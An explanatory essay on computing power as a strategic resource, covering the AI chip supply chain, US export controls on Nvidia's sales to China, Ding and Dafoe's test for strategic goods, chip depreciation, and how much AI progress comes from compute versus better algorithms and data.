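# Computing Power as a Strategic Resource, and What That Makes of the Companies That Supply It

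## Computing power, its suppliers and the two roles a company can play

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic that artificial intelligence (AI) needs. It comes from specialised chips that run by the thousand in data centres. A few companies design, make and rent out these chips, and governments now watch closely what those companies sell and to whom. The US government forbids some sales to China and allows others under conditions. It also uses access to chips as an inducement. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a May 2025 deal under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced chips a year from Nvidia, the leading American designer.

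Such measures rest on a comparison with older resources. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that compute now holds the place that oil and steel capacity once held, because it is scarce, concentrated, controllable and useful to both economies and armies. The essay concedes that others disagree. Some analysts consider compute one input among several, about as important as talent or data. Others regard it as an abundant commodity that no state can usefully control, since engineers keep finding ways to do the same work with less of it. A strategic resource is one that matters to national power and that companies and armed services, left to themselves, would handle in ways that hurt the nation against its rivals. A government has grounds to interfere in Nvidia's business if compute fits that description; otherwise, the interference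 mostly does harm.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. When a user types a question, software converts the words into numbers, and the computer combines them with the parameters through multiplication and addition, layer by layer, to produce the next fragment of an answer. Each step is simple, but there are an enormous number of them. Most do not depend on one another, so a processor that performs thousands at once finishes long before one that performs them one at a time.

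Graphics chips already worked this way, because a computer game has to calculate the colour of many dots on a screen at once. Nvidia began in 1993 by making these chips for PC games. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used its graphics processing units (GPUs) to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what a photograph shows, and Nvidia then redirected its investment towards AI, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts. The term "AI chip" covers these GPUs and processors designed for AI from the start, such as Google's TPUs (tensor processing units).

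Companies use the chips both to train models and to run them. In training, a program shows the model a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the next guess better. It repeats this over trillions of words. Running the model, called inference, uses the parameters to answer without changing them. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two operations per parameter for each fragment of text. Training takes about six, because working out the correction takes roughly twice as many operations as making the guess.

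For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 475 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days, if the work divides evenly. Writing a 500-fragment answer with the finished model takes about 10¹⁴ operations, or a quarter of a second of arithmetic on one chip. Training therefore requires a very large amount of computation once, while running the model requires a tiny amount each time a user asks a question.

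Those 475 years are the reason for data centres. An operator mounts the chips in servers, adds memory and storage, connects the servers with a network fast enough for them to work on one job together, and removes the heat. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the International Energy Agency, cited by ABC News, expected that figure to rise by another 75% in 2026. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, about 33% from training for longer and only about 27% from better chips. A buyer who cannot get the best chips can therefore make up some of the difference by using more chips or training for longer, but this takes more electricity and money.

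In practice, the line between training and running a model is blurry. IAPS lists other uses that compete for the same machines: research experiments, generating artificial training data, and further training to refine a finished model. Because the same chip can do all of this, a government that blocks its sale blocks every use. To stop only some uses, it has to find out what the customer is doing.

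### From the lithography machine to the cloud

Making Nvidia's H200 chip depends first on the Dutch company ASML, which builds lithography machines, the equipment that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which is very hard to make. According to the University of Illinois teaching text *Computer creation and supply chains*, the machine strikes 50,000 droplets of tin every second, two or three times each, and heats them to 40 times the temperature of the sun. The silicon wafer and the mask that carries the pattern jerk back and forth at 60 miles an hour and must be positioned to within nanometres. ASML took more than 30 years to turn the concept into a commercially useful machine. It sells the machines to companies that own chip factories.

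TSMC, in Taiwan, is the most important of those customers. It is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design. Samsung of South Korea also runs a foundry business.

Nvidia designs the H200 but owns no chip factories. It pays TSMC to make the processors and sells the finished product to cloud providers, server makers and AI companies. AMD, a smaller American rival, does the same with its own designs. Google also designs chips, called TPUs, with help from Broadcom, another American company, but it puts them in its own data centres. IAPS wrote that, as of 2025, Google rented these chips to customers and did not sell them.

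A processor this fast spends much of its time waiting for data, so it also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of several memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory and sell it to chip designers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which governs sales of the H200 to China, sets ceilings on both a chip's processing performance and the speed of its memory.

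Packaging then joins the processor and memory into a single working part. TSMC does much of this too, with a technique it calls CoWoS. The industry once considered packaging a minor last step. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that this has changed because packaging affects the chip's speed, heat and power use, and a fault at this stage can spoil several expensive components at once. The same work reports that Nvidia's annual filing names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors. Companies like these assemble chips into equipment that a data centre can install.

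The last supplier is the cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that fills data centres with this equipment and rents out the computing power to AI developers, ordinary businesses and universities. Renting gives customers remote access, so a company in one country can use chips in another without owning or receiving them. Who controls the cloud account can therefore matter as much as who holds the hardware. A US rule of November 2026 extends export controls to some of this business.

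Orders move up this chain from each buyer to its suppliers. If a chatbot gains users, its developer rents more capacity, the cloud provider buys more chips, Nvidia books more production at TSMC and more memory from Micron, and in time TSMC may order another machine from ASML. At several of these steps the buyer has only one to three sellers to choose from. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, ranks compute as AI's most concentrated input. A government that wants to steer the trade therefore has only a few companies to instruct.

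### Market signals and policy instruments

When cloud providers want more chips than Nvidia can deliver and will pay more to get them, Nvidia has a strong reason to build more. Anyone who watches its orders to TSMC can see that demand has risen. In this role the company transmits a market signal, meaning information about scarcity, demand or expectations that a price, an order, an investment or a share price carries. In a current example, ABC News reports that memory makers are shifting production towards AI, which squeezes supplies for consumer electronics and pushes prices up. A phone maker can infer from those prices how much AI companies are willing to pay for the same factories.

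Nvidia's other role, as a policy instrument, became public on September 1, 2022. A policy instrument is a means by which a state pursues its aims, in this case a company whose sales, output or ownership the state directs. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes new restrictions that stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. Washington made that decision, so the missing sales were not evidence that Chinese companies had lost interest.

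A company can serve government policy by making a sale as well as by refusing one. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security that permitting the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The same shipment would bring Nvidia revenue and, the department believes, benefit American technology. For any sale or refusal, it is useful to ask whether the company would have acted the same way if the government had said nothing, though people outside the company often cannot tell.

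The conditions of the January rule show how hard it can be to separate the two roles. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of shipments to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, licensed sales to China stop at 50,000, whether Chinese buyers want 60,000 or 600,000. Sales at that limit show only that demand is at least that large. Lower sales could mean that buyers found the chip too old or too expensive, that the department was slow to issue licences, or that Beijing pressured buyers, since Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that China has warned its companies against buying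 American chips.

Under the rule, Nvidia can sell one more H200 in China for every two it sells in the United States, so it has a reason to keep selling an older chip at home that it might otherwise discontinue. Strong domestic sales of the H200 would then partly reflect the rule, which makes even the American sales figure less informative.

This mixture is the practical problem, and it has become a political one. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee to answer questions about the smuggling of the company's chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of national security, and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Why the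 government let him is the harder question, because a government that licenses a company's sales shares responsibility for them, and it becomes difficult to separate the company's judgement from the government's.

### How Washington came to control the chips

Before 2022 the United States treated most of these chips as ordinary goods, and refused to export them to China mainly where they had a likely military use or where a sale would erode its technological edge, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023). In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, gave up the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and called for "as large of a lead as possible", in a speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export controls, announced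 the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It broadened them in October 2023. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025, under a new president, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. The H200 rule took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, which had gone unenforced for a year and a half, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

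### The decisions at stake

An official must decide whether compute deserves special treatment or is just another expensive input. If it does, the official must also decide whether to refuse a licence, make the seller investigate its customers, claim part of the revenue, buy shares in the company or reserve some of its output. An investor who sees Nvidia's orders jump has to judge how much of the jump comes from buyers hurrying to beat a new regulation. A senator who hears Huang advise against a control has to decide how much weight to give the advice, since Huang knows the industry far better than the committee does, but his company earns more if the committee agrees with him.

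## How to test whether a resource is strategic

Calling a good strategic brings it money and attention from the top of government, so ministries and companies have a reason to use the word for whatever they make or buy. Few of them define it. In 1985 the political scientist David Baldwin wrote that the argument over what counts as a strategic good had already lasted thirty years. A common answer was that a good is strategic if armies can use it, but armies use nearly everything. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, an article in the journal *Security Studies*, proposed a stricter test:

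Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

### Why the factors multiply

Importance is how much a good contributes to a country's economy or armed forces. Freight transport scores higher than high fashion.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. When a company pays for basic research, other companies learn from the results for free, so companies do less of it than would be best for the country. Ding and Dafoe apply the same idea to the armed services. A navy has little reason to spend its budget on equipment that would mostly help the air force. A high score for externalities means that companies and services acting in their own interest will make decisions that are bad for the nation.

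Nationalization here means how far the externality helps or hurts one country relative to its rivals, not the state taking over companies. Advances in basic medicine spread across borders, so they may deserve public money but give no country much of a lead.

The table applies the formula to four of Ding and Dafoe's examples, with made-up scores between 0 and 1.

| Good | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Strategic level |
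|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.036 |
| A brewing technique that improves with practice | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.028 |
| Basic medical research | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.072 |
| Aircraft engines | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 |

Infantry platoons cannot do without the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily build or buy such weapons, so an army can get what it needs simply by ordering it. The factor scores should therefore be multiplied rather than added, because the government has almost nothing to correct when a good scores close to zero on any factor. Adding would give machine guns 1.75 and aircraft engines 2.4, so the gun would seem nearly three quarters as strategic as the engine. Multiplying puts the gun's score at 7% of the engine's.

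A good can also score low because the state has already dealt with the problem. Ding and Dafoe give the example of nuclear weapons, which are enormously important, but which governments may already manage with all the consequences in mind. By the same reasoning, a government that already licenses chip exports should assess the harm that remains under its current rules rather than the harm that would occur without them.

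The formula has no units, and Ding and Dafoe offer no method for scoring its factors. In their table, they reduce each factor to 1 or 0. Two officials can therefore apply the test to computing power and disagree about the result, but they will at least have to say which factor they disagree about.

### Three kinds of externality

A cumulative externality arises when early leaders build an advantage that latecomers struggle to overcome. Aircraft engines are the standard example. Research is expensive, and much of the skill comes only from having built earlier engines. China's defence firms still trail the best makers despite government support. A company deciding whether to enter this business considers its own likely losses but not what the country loses by having no engine maker, so it invests less than would be best for the country.

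Infrastructure externalities come from technologies that improve much of the economy or the armed forces at once. Between 1850 and 1890, American railways let workers move to better jobs, factories produce for larger markets, and fresh food reach distant cities. A railway company could charge for tickets and freight but could not collect a share of all these gains, so it had too little reason to build. Military services can also neglect benefits that go to other services. Germany had better radar than Britain in the 1930s, but its navy shared nothing with its air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off.

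The third kind, dependency, is the danger that someone will cut off a supply that has few substitutes. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. A German manufacturer had no reason to factor the harm from a possible British blockade into the price of a shipment. When the blockade came, it harmed the whole army, and Germany might have lost the war much sooner if its chemists had not learned to make a synthetic replacement.

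Ding and Dafoe place oil under all three kinds. A few large companies dominate the industry, oil improves transport and production throughout an economy, and an enemy can cut it off. Japan depended on the United States for 80% of its oil before the American embargo of 1941. Chips also fit all three kinds. Few companies can afford the research and factories or build up the experience needed, better chips improve computers, machine tools and robots, and a small group of suppliers serves both weapons makers and civilian industry.

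That verdict covers integrated circuits in general since 1980, so it does not settle the matter for AI chips. It is also open to dispute, because Ding and Dafoe themselves cite a 1988 study which found that semiconductor companies capture most of the benefit of their own research, which would give them little reason to underinvest. For AI as a whole, Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure externality the most important and say that dependency has received disproportionate attention. If they are right, helping factories and hospitals use AI deserves more effort than most debates about chips would suggest.

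The main worry behind US export controls is a different externality. When Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese company, both sides gain, but Americans who took no part in the sale may lose if the chip helps to improve a rival's weapons. Neither party has any reason to include that loss in the price. This externality is highly rivalrous, but it does not fit neatly under any of the three headings, which mostly concern underinvestment and the loss of one's own supply. Ding and Dafoe allow for further kinds, so an official who applies the test to exports should add this one.

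### What went wrong with Washington's lists

In the 1980s and early 1990s, American government departments, academics and industry groups, alarmed by Japan's progress, published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe reviewed these lists to see which choices their test would have changed.

Some of the alarm came from bad counting. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, and several councils and commissions followed. The department had classified whole industries as high-tech, so its category for office and computing machines included cash registers and scales. When analysts counted high-tech products instead, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

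Calling a whole industry strategic can lead to policy that is too broad, as happened with machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal parts. In 1986 the US government declared the entire industry strategic and negotiated five-year limits on exports to the United States from Japan and other countries. Many of these tools were mature, standard models that several countries made. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were beginning to reduce American dependence on Japan, and the limits held them back. The government should have concentrated on the few narrow fields that Japan did dominate, such as machines for grinding ceramics.

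Meanwhile, the Defense Department's lists missed a real danger. In November 1988 Avtex, an American clothing-fibre company, announced that foreign competition was forcing it to close. It turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre essential to missiles and rockets. The military could have approved another supplier or adapted another fibre, but not before the existing stock ran out, so officials and aerospace companies had to negotiate a deal to keep Avtex open. Nobody had looked for a weak supplier of an ordinary material like rayon, because the lists ranked technologies by their value to the long-term superiority of American weapons.

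Looser thinking had helped produce both kinds of error. The government set up a National Critical Technologies Panel in 1990 to say what a critical technology was, but the panel published no criteria and left the choice to the judgement of its 13 members. Ding and Dafoe do not say that better lists would have changed the outcome of the rivalry. Japan's economic troubles later weakened its machine tool industry and removed the danger anyway. Ding and Dafoe also chose the examples with hindsight, to illustrate their framework. Even so, the cases are a good argument for being specific. "Semiconductors" is as broad a category as machine tools were, since it includes both the processors that train AI models and those that control washing machines.

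### Why a strategic good may still be best left alone

Correctly identifying a resource as strategic can still support two opposite policies. Ding and Dafoe give the example of chipmaking equipment, about half of which came from American companies when they wrote. China's dependence on this equipment lets Washington put pressure on it, which is a reason to refuse to sell. But the business is also cumulative, because revenue pays for research on the next generation of machines, and that is a reason to sell as much as possible. If the United States refuses alone, European and Japanese competitors could take the orders and use the money to catch up. The cost of a ban therefore depends on whether the allies join in, and officials cannot calculate it from American sales alone.

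Winston Churchill faced a similar conflict when he had to decide whether the British navy should switch from coal to oil. Oil-burning ships were faster and had a greater range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import its oil from far away. The switch improved the whole fleet but made it dependent on foreign supply. A country whose hospitals and ministries rely on imported AI chips makes much the same trade-off.

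Ding and Dafoe also warn against intervening in a market just because the good is strategic. Governments overrun their budgets, companies lobby for subsidies they do not need, and public money can drive out private investment. These failures may do more harm than the market failure the policy was supposed to correct. The test shows where a government has reason to look closely, but the government still has to compare a specific measure with doing nothing. A high score for compute would not by itself justify a licence requirement, let alone a government shareholding in Intel.

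### The simpler test from IAPS

The four IAPS criteria (scarce, controllable, concentrated and useful) are easier to remember than Ding and Dafoe's formula. Usefulness corresponds to importance in that formula, and concentration is a large part of dependency. Controllability is a sensible addition because Ding and Dafoe say when a government has a reason to act, but an official also needs to know whether action can work.

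The list leaves out the externality. IAPS supports its claim of scarcity with the price of Nvidia's best GPU, which had tripled in five years, adjusted for inflation. But markets normally deal with scarcity through high prices, which encourage suppliers to build more and buyers to use less. To justify interference, someone has to explain why that process would leave the country worse off, and none of the four criteria requires that explanation.

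The list also omits rivalry. A good can be extremely useful to every country without giving any of them an advantage. The list leaves out infrastructure effects too, the ones that Ding and Dafoe consider most important for AI. Scarcity, concentration and controllability all make a good easier to withhold, so an official who relies on the list alone will tend to think about denying compute to others, and much less about using it well at home.

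### What the oil comparison gets right

The comparison of computing power to oil and steel has reached official policy. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica to coordinate AI supply chains with partner countries. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary for economic affairs, said that after a century of oil and steel, "the 21st century is going to run on compute and minerals", according to Decode39's *Undersecretary Helberg explains Pax Silica and the Indo-Pacific AI play*.

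Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, prefer the comparison with oil to the more common one with nuclear technology. Private companies develop chips and AI, and both civilians and governments use them for many purposes, which is much closer to the history of oil. The choice of comparison affects which policies people consider. The nuclear comparison suggests stopping the spread of the technology, whereas Russell and McGravey recommend rules to keep the domestic market stable and international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips.

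The history of oil also suggests that a data centre on national soil may give a government less control than it thinks. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the "sovereign AI" that Nvidia and others now sell to governments with the agreements that gave American and British companies control of Middle Eastern oil. The producing countries later took over their oil industries but still depended on foreign expertise, because their workers had mostly learned to operate other people's machines. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk where a country's AI developers learn on Nvidia's tools and pay for software licences by the number of Nvidia GPUs they use.

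Yew and colleagues acknowledge that this trade runs in the opposite direction from the oil trade. Nvidia goes abroad to sell something the host country lacks, whereas oil companies went abroad to obtain something it had. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* considers whether a country such as the United Arab Emirates could become an "AI oil state" by renting out computing power, and notes that it would probably still have to import its chips from a great power. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, did not need another country's permission to have oil.

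This difference also makes supply harder to predict. A reader commenting on Peter Wildeford's newsletter points out that compute is manufactured rather than discovered, and recalls the optical fibre that companies laid in the late 1990s. Better equipment then let each fibre carry more data, and much of the network sat unused. Something similar could happen to data centres.

Steel is a closer match in this respect, because a country can build mills as it can build chip factories. But steel is an awkward precedent for a permanent policy. Ding and Dafoe judge that it stopped being strategic in the 1990s, though it remained important. Steelmaking methods had become standard and spread around the world. The United States was also more willing to compromise over steel than over supercomputers, where experience with one generation helped a company build the next.

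### Old chips and idle hours

Computing time, unlike oil, cannot be stored for later use. If an operator leaves 10,000 chips idle for a day, 240,000 chip-hours are lost. At $2.35 an hour, the price of a one-year rental contract for Nvidia's H100 in March 2026 according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, that is $564,000 of lost output. Operators therefore try to keep their machines busy, which leaves little spare capacity for an emergency. Leicht concludes that an interruption hurts a country immediately, because it can build a petroleum reserve but cannot stockpile a chatbot's answers.

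A reserve has partial substitutes. A finished model preserves the result of months of training, though running it still takes chips. A company can also buy chips before it needs them. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* reports that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, told investors it had enough high-end chips for several more rounds of training. But stockpiled chips lose value as better ones appear, whereas new oil discoveries do not make stored crude obsolete.

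How fast chips lose value is disputed, because billions of dollars in reported profit depend on the answer. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate this loss by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, Fortune (2025) reports. Advisor Perspectives' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) puts a chip's productive life closer to three years than to the five that accountants assume. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip's productive life can end while it still works. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, so an operator with a limited power supply may earn more by replacing a working chip with a new one.

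Old chips have so far held their value better than these forecasts predicted. The H100's rental price rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. In August 2026 the cloud provider CoreWeave disclosed a contract running into 2029 for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. CoreWeave benefits if people believe old chips hold their value, but a signed contract is better evidence than an opinion. The contract may still reflect the current shortage more than the value of the chips themselves. If supply catches up with demand, customers will have less reason to rent a nine-year-old processor.

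For a government, it is useful to distinguish the work an old chip can still do from the work it can do at the frontier. Epoch AI measured how long after a chip's release developers still used it to train one of the ten largest models of the day. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The hardware lasts far longer. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google's cloud retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and that operators of one American research cluster physically replaced only 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. So developers stop using a chip to train the largest models after about four years, but it can still be used to run chatbots or analyse satellite images for several more.

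### What an embargo does to chips already in place

Cutting off supply has less effect when a resource is durable. A navy burns its oil, so an embargo begins to hurt as the tanks run down, but chips can be used again and again. American rules restrict only new exports. In its guidance, BIS (2026) tells exporters to seek a licence before supplying advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even at addresses in other countries. Refusing the licence doesn't stop those companies from using the chips they already have.

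Suppose two countries each have 100,000 identical chips, and an embargo cuts one of them off from new ones. If 1% of chips fail each year, that country still has about 96,000 after four years and can do nearly everything it could before. But if the other country doubles its stock every year, it has 1.6 million by then, about 17 times as many.

An official should therefore expect a chip ban to widen a gap over several years, but not to stop a military program that already has the machines it needs. The real gap would be smaller than the one in this example, which assumes that no chips get through and that the country makes none of its own. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* compares chip bans with the sanctions on Russian oil and argues that a ban usually works like a heavy tax, raising the price while smuggling continues as long as it is profitable.

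The comparison with oil works better for rented computing power than for chips. A cloud provider can close a foreign customer's account in an afternoon, leaving the customer with no hardware to fall back on.

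## Checking whether computing power is decisive and scarce

Compute matters to a country only because of the AI it makes possible. Its importance therefore depends on how much AI adds to the economy and the armed forces, and on how much of AI's ability comes from chips rather than from better software or data. Figures that leading developers published in late 2026 make the role of chips harder to judge than it seemed a year earlier.

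### What more compute buys

More compute lets a developer train a model with more parameters, on more text, or both. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how regularities like this one made the compute budget look like a single measure of how advanced a developer was.

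Broader measures of AI capability have also risen along with compute, which matters because a lower loss does not by itself make a model more useful. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that this length and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. These trends can't show how much of the improvement compute caused, because budgets, data and the number of researchers grew at the same time.

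Compute also helps after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and generating each piece of that text takes computation. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks this has probably sped up AI progress. Some recent models' answers keep improving even when users let the models use far more computation on a task than they ever used on one in training. If two armies download the same model of this kind, the army with more chips can get better answers from it.

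Researchers also need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple formula for this:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times as much labour with the same chips gives about 3.5 times the progress, whereas ten times as much of both gives ten times. The exponents are a modelling choice, but adding labour without adding chips does bring diminishing returns, and this limit matters more as AI takes over some of the labour. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the extra chips that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy for its faster researchers.

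Finally, a developer needs chips to serve its customers. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, and that the company tightened its usage limits at peak hours to manage demand. A developer short of chips has to ration its model, charge more for it or serve a worse one, however good its researchers are.

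### How much of the progress came from better algorithms

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published new evidence on December 4, 2026. According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities over the past few years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any training run above that level.

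For comparison, the highest estimate that Our World in Data lists is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two companies are close rivals. On Anthropic's internal index of capability, its best released model scored 179.4 in November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, though Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in their public ones. The compute comparison is loose, because the OpenAI figure is an outside estimate for an earlier version and Anthropic did not give a number for each model. Still, if compute in the final training run alone determined capability, OpenAI should be well ahead.

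Part of the explanation is that developers now get much of the improvement in their models from a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss from the first stage does not depend on the second. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index, according to 机器之心. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149.

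Anthropic still needs many chips. Kaplan also wrote that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use it. The company's spending supports that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million hours on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. At $2.35 an hour, the rental price of an H100 in March 2026, the run would cost about $163 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. An official who looks only at the final training run will badly underestimate how much compute a leading developer needs.

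Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Estimates vary widely. One study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed fell threefold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines results from many tests on a single scale, estimates about sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025 by tracking the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far.

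A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that a few wasteful models drive this result. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 reached their level by using a great deal of computing power rather than efficient methods, so whichever model matched them next looked extremely efficient. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve. But a country trying to catch up may care more about the higher figure, because it only has to match a result that someone else has already reached using more computing power.

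The middle estimate allows a rough division of the credit between compute and efficiency. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, their combined growth is about 26-fold. Compute accounts for about 45% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. That would make compute a very large contributor but not the dominant one, which is close to what Kaplan describes.

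The division assumes that algorithms and compute are separate, but they are not entirely separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help little or even do some harm in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. Relatedly, Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecasts that spending on compute speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

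In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations with at most 10¹⁹ operations each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better designs reduced it only 3.7-fold. Patel and Han suspect that better designs mattered mainly because they allowed much larger training runs without the process breaking down, which their small models could not test. If they are right, a laboratory without a large cluster can read about a new technique on the day it comes out and still gain little from it.

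Catching up nevertheless seems to be quick. The best open-weight models, which anyone with suitable chips can run because their parameters are published, are Chinese. They trail the best publicly available closed models by only months. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%, according to an Epoch AI estimate that IAPS cites. A fivefold advantage in compute has therefore coincided with a lead of months, at least among public models. The lead is probably longer among unreleased models, since Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, almost seven points above the best one it sells.

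### Why cheaper AI can increase the demand for chips

A country might expect to need fewer chips if each year's software needs less compute to do the same work. The savings are large. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games at different dates. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a hard science exam for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another could do it for 0.04 cents.

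These are prices, which can differ from costs. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls fastest when the ability is new (75-fold a year at first, 4.7-fold two years later), possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Subsidies from investors may also explain some of the fall. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, pointed out that AI companies have run large losses, so customers may not be paying the full cost of what they use.

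Whether the savings reduce total demand for compute depends on how customers respond to lower prices. For example, a company might review 1 million contracts a year at $1 each, using one unit of compute per review. New software then cuts the compute needed per review to a tenth, and the price falls to 10 cents. The company will need 1.5 million units if customers now order 15 million reviews, 50% more than before, but only 500,000 units if they order 5 million. More generally, when efficiency improves by a factor k and the price falls in step, demand for compute changes by a factor of k^(e−1), where e is the price elasticity of demand, or how strongly customers respond to price. Demand for compute therefore rises if e is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

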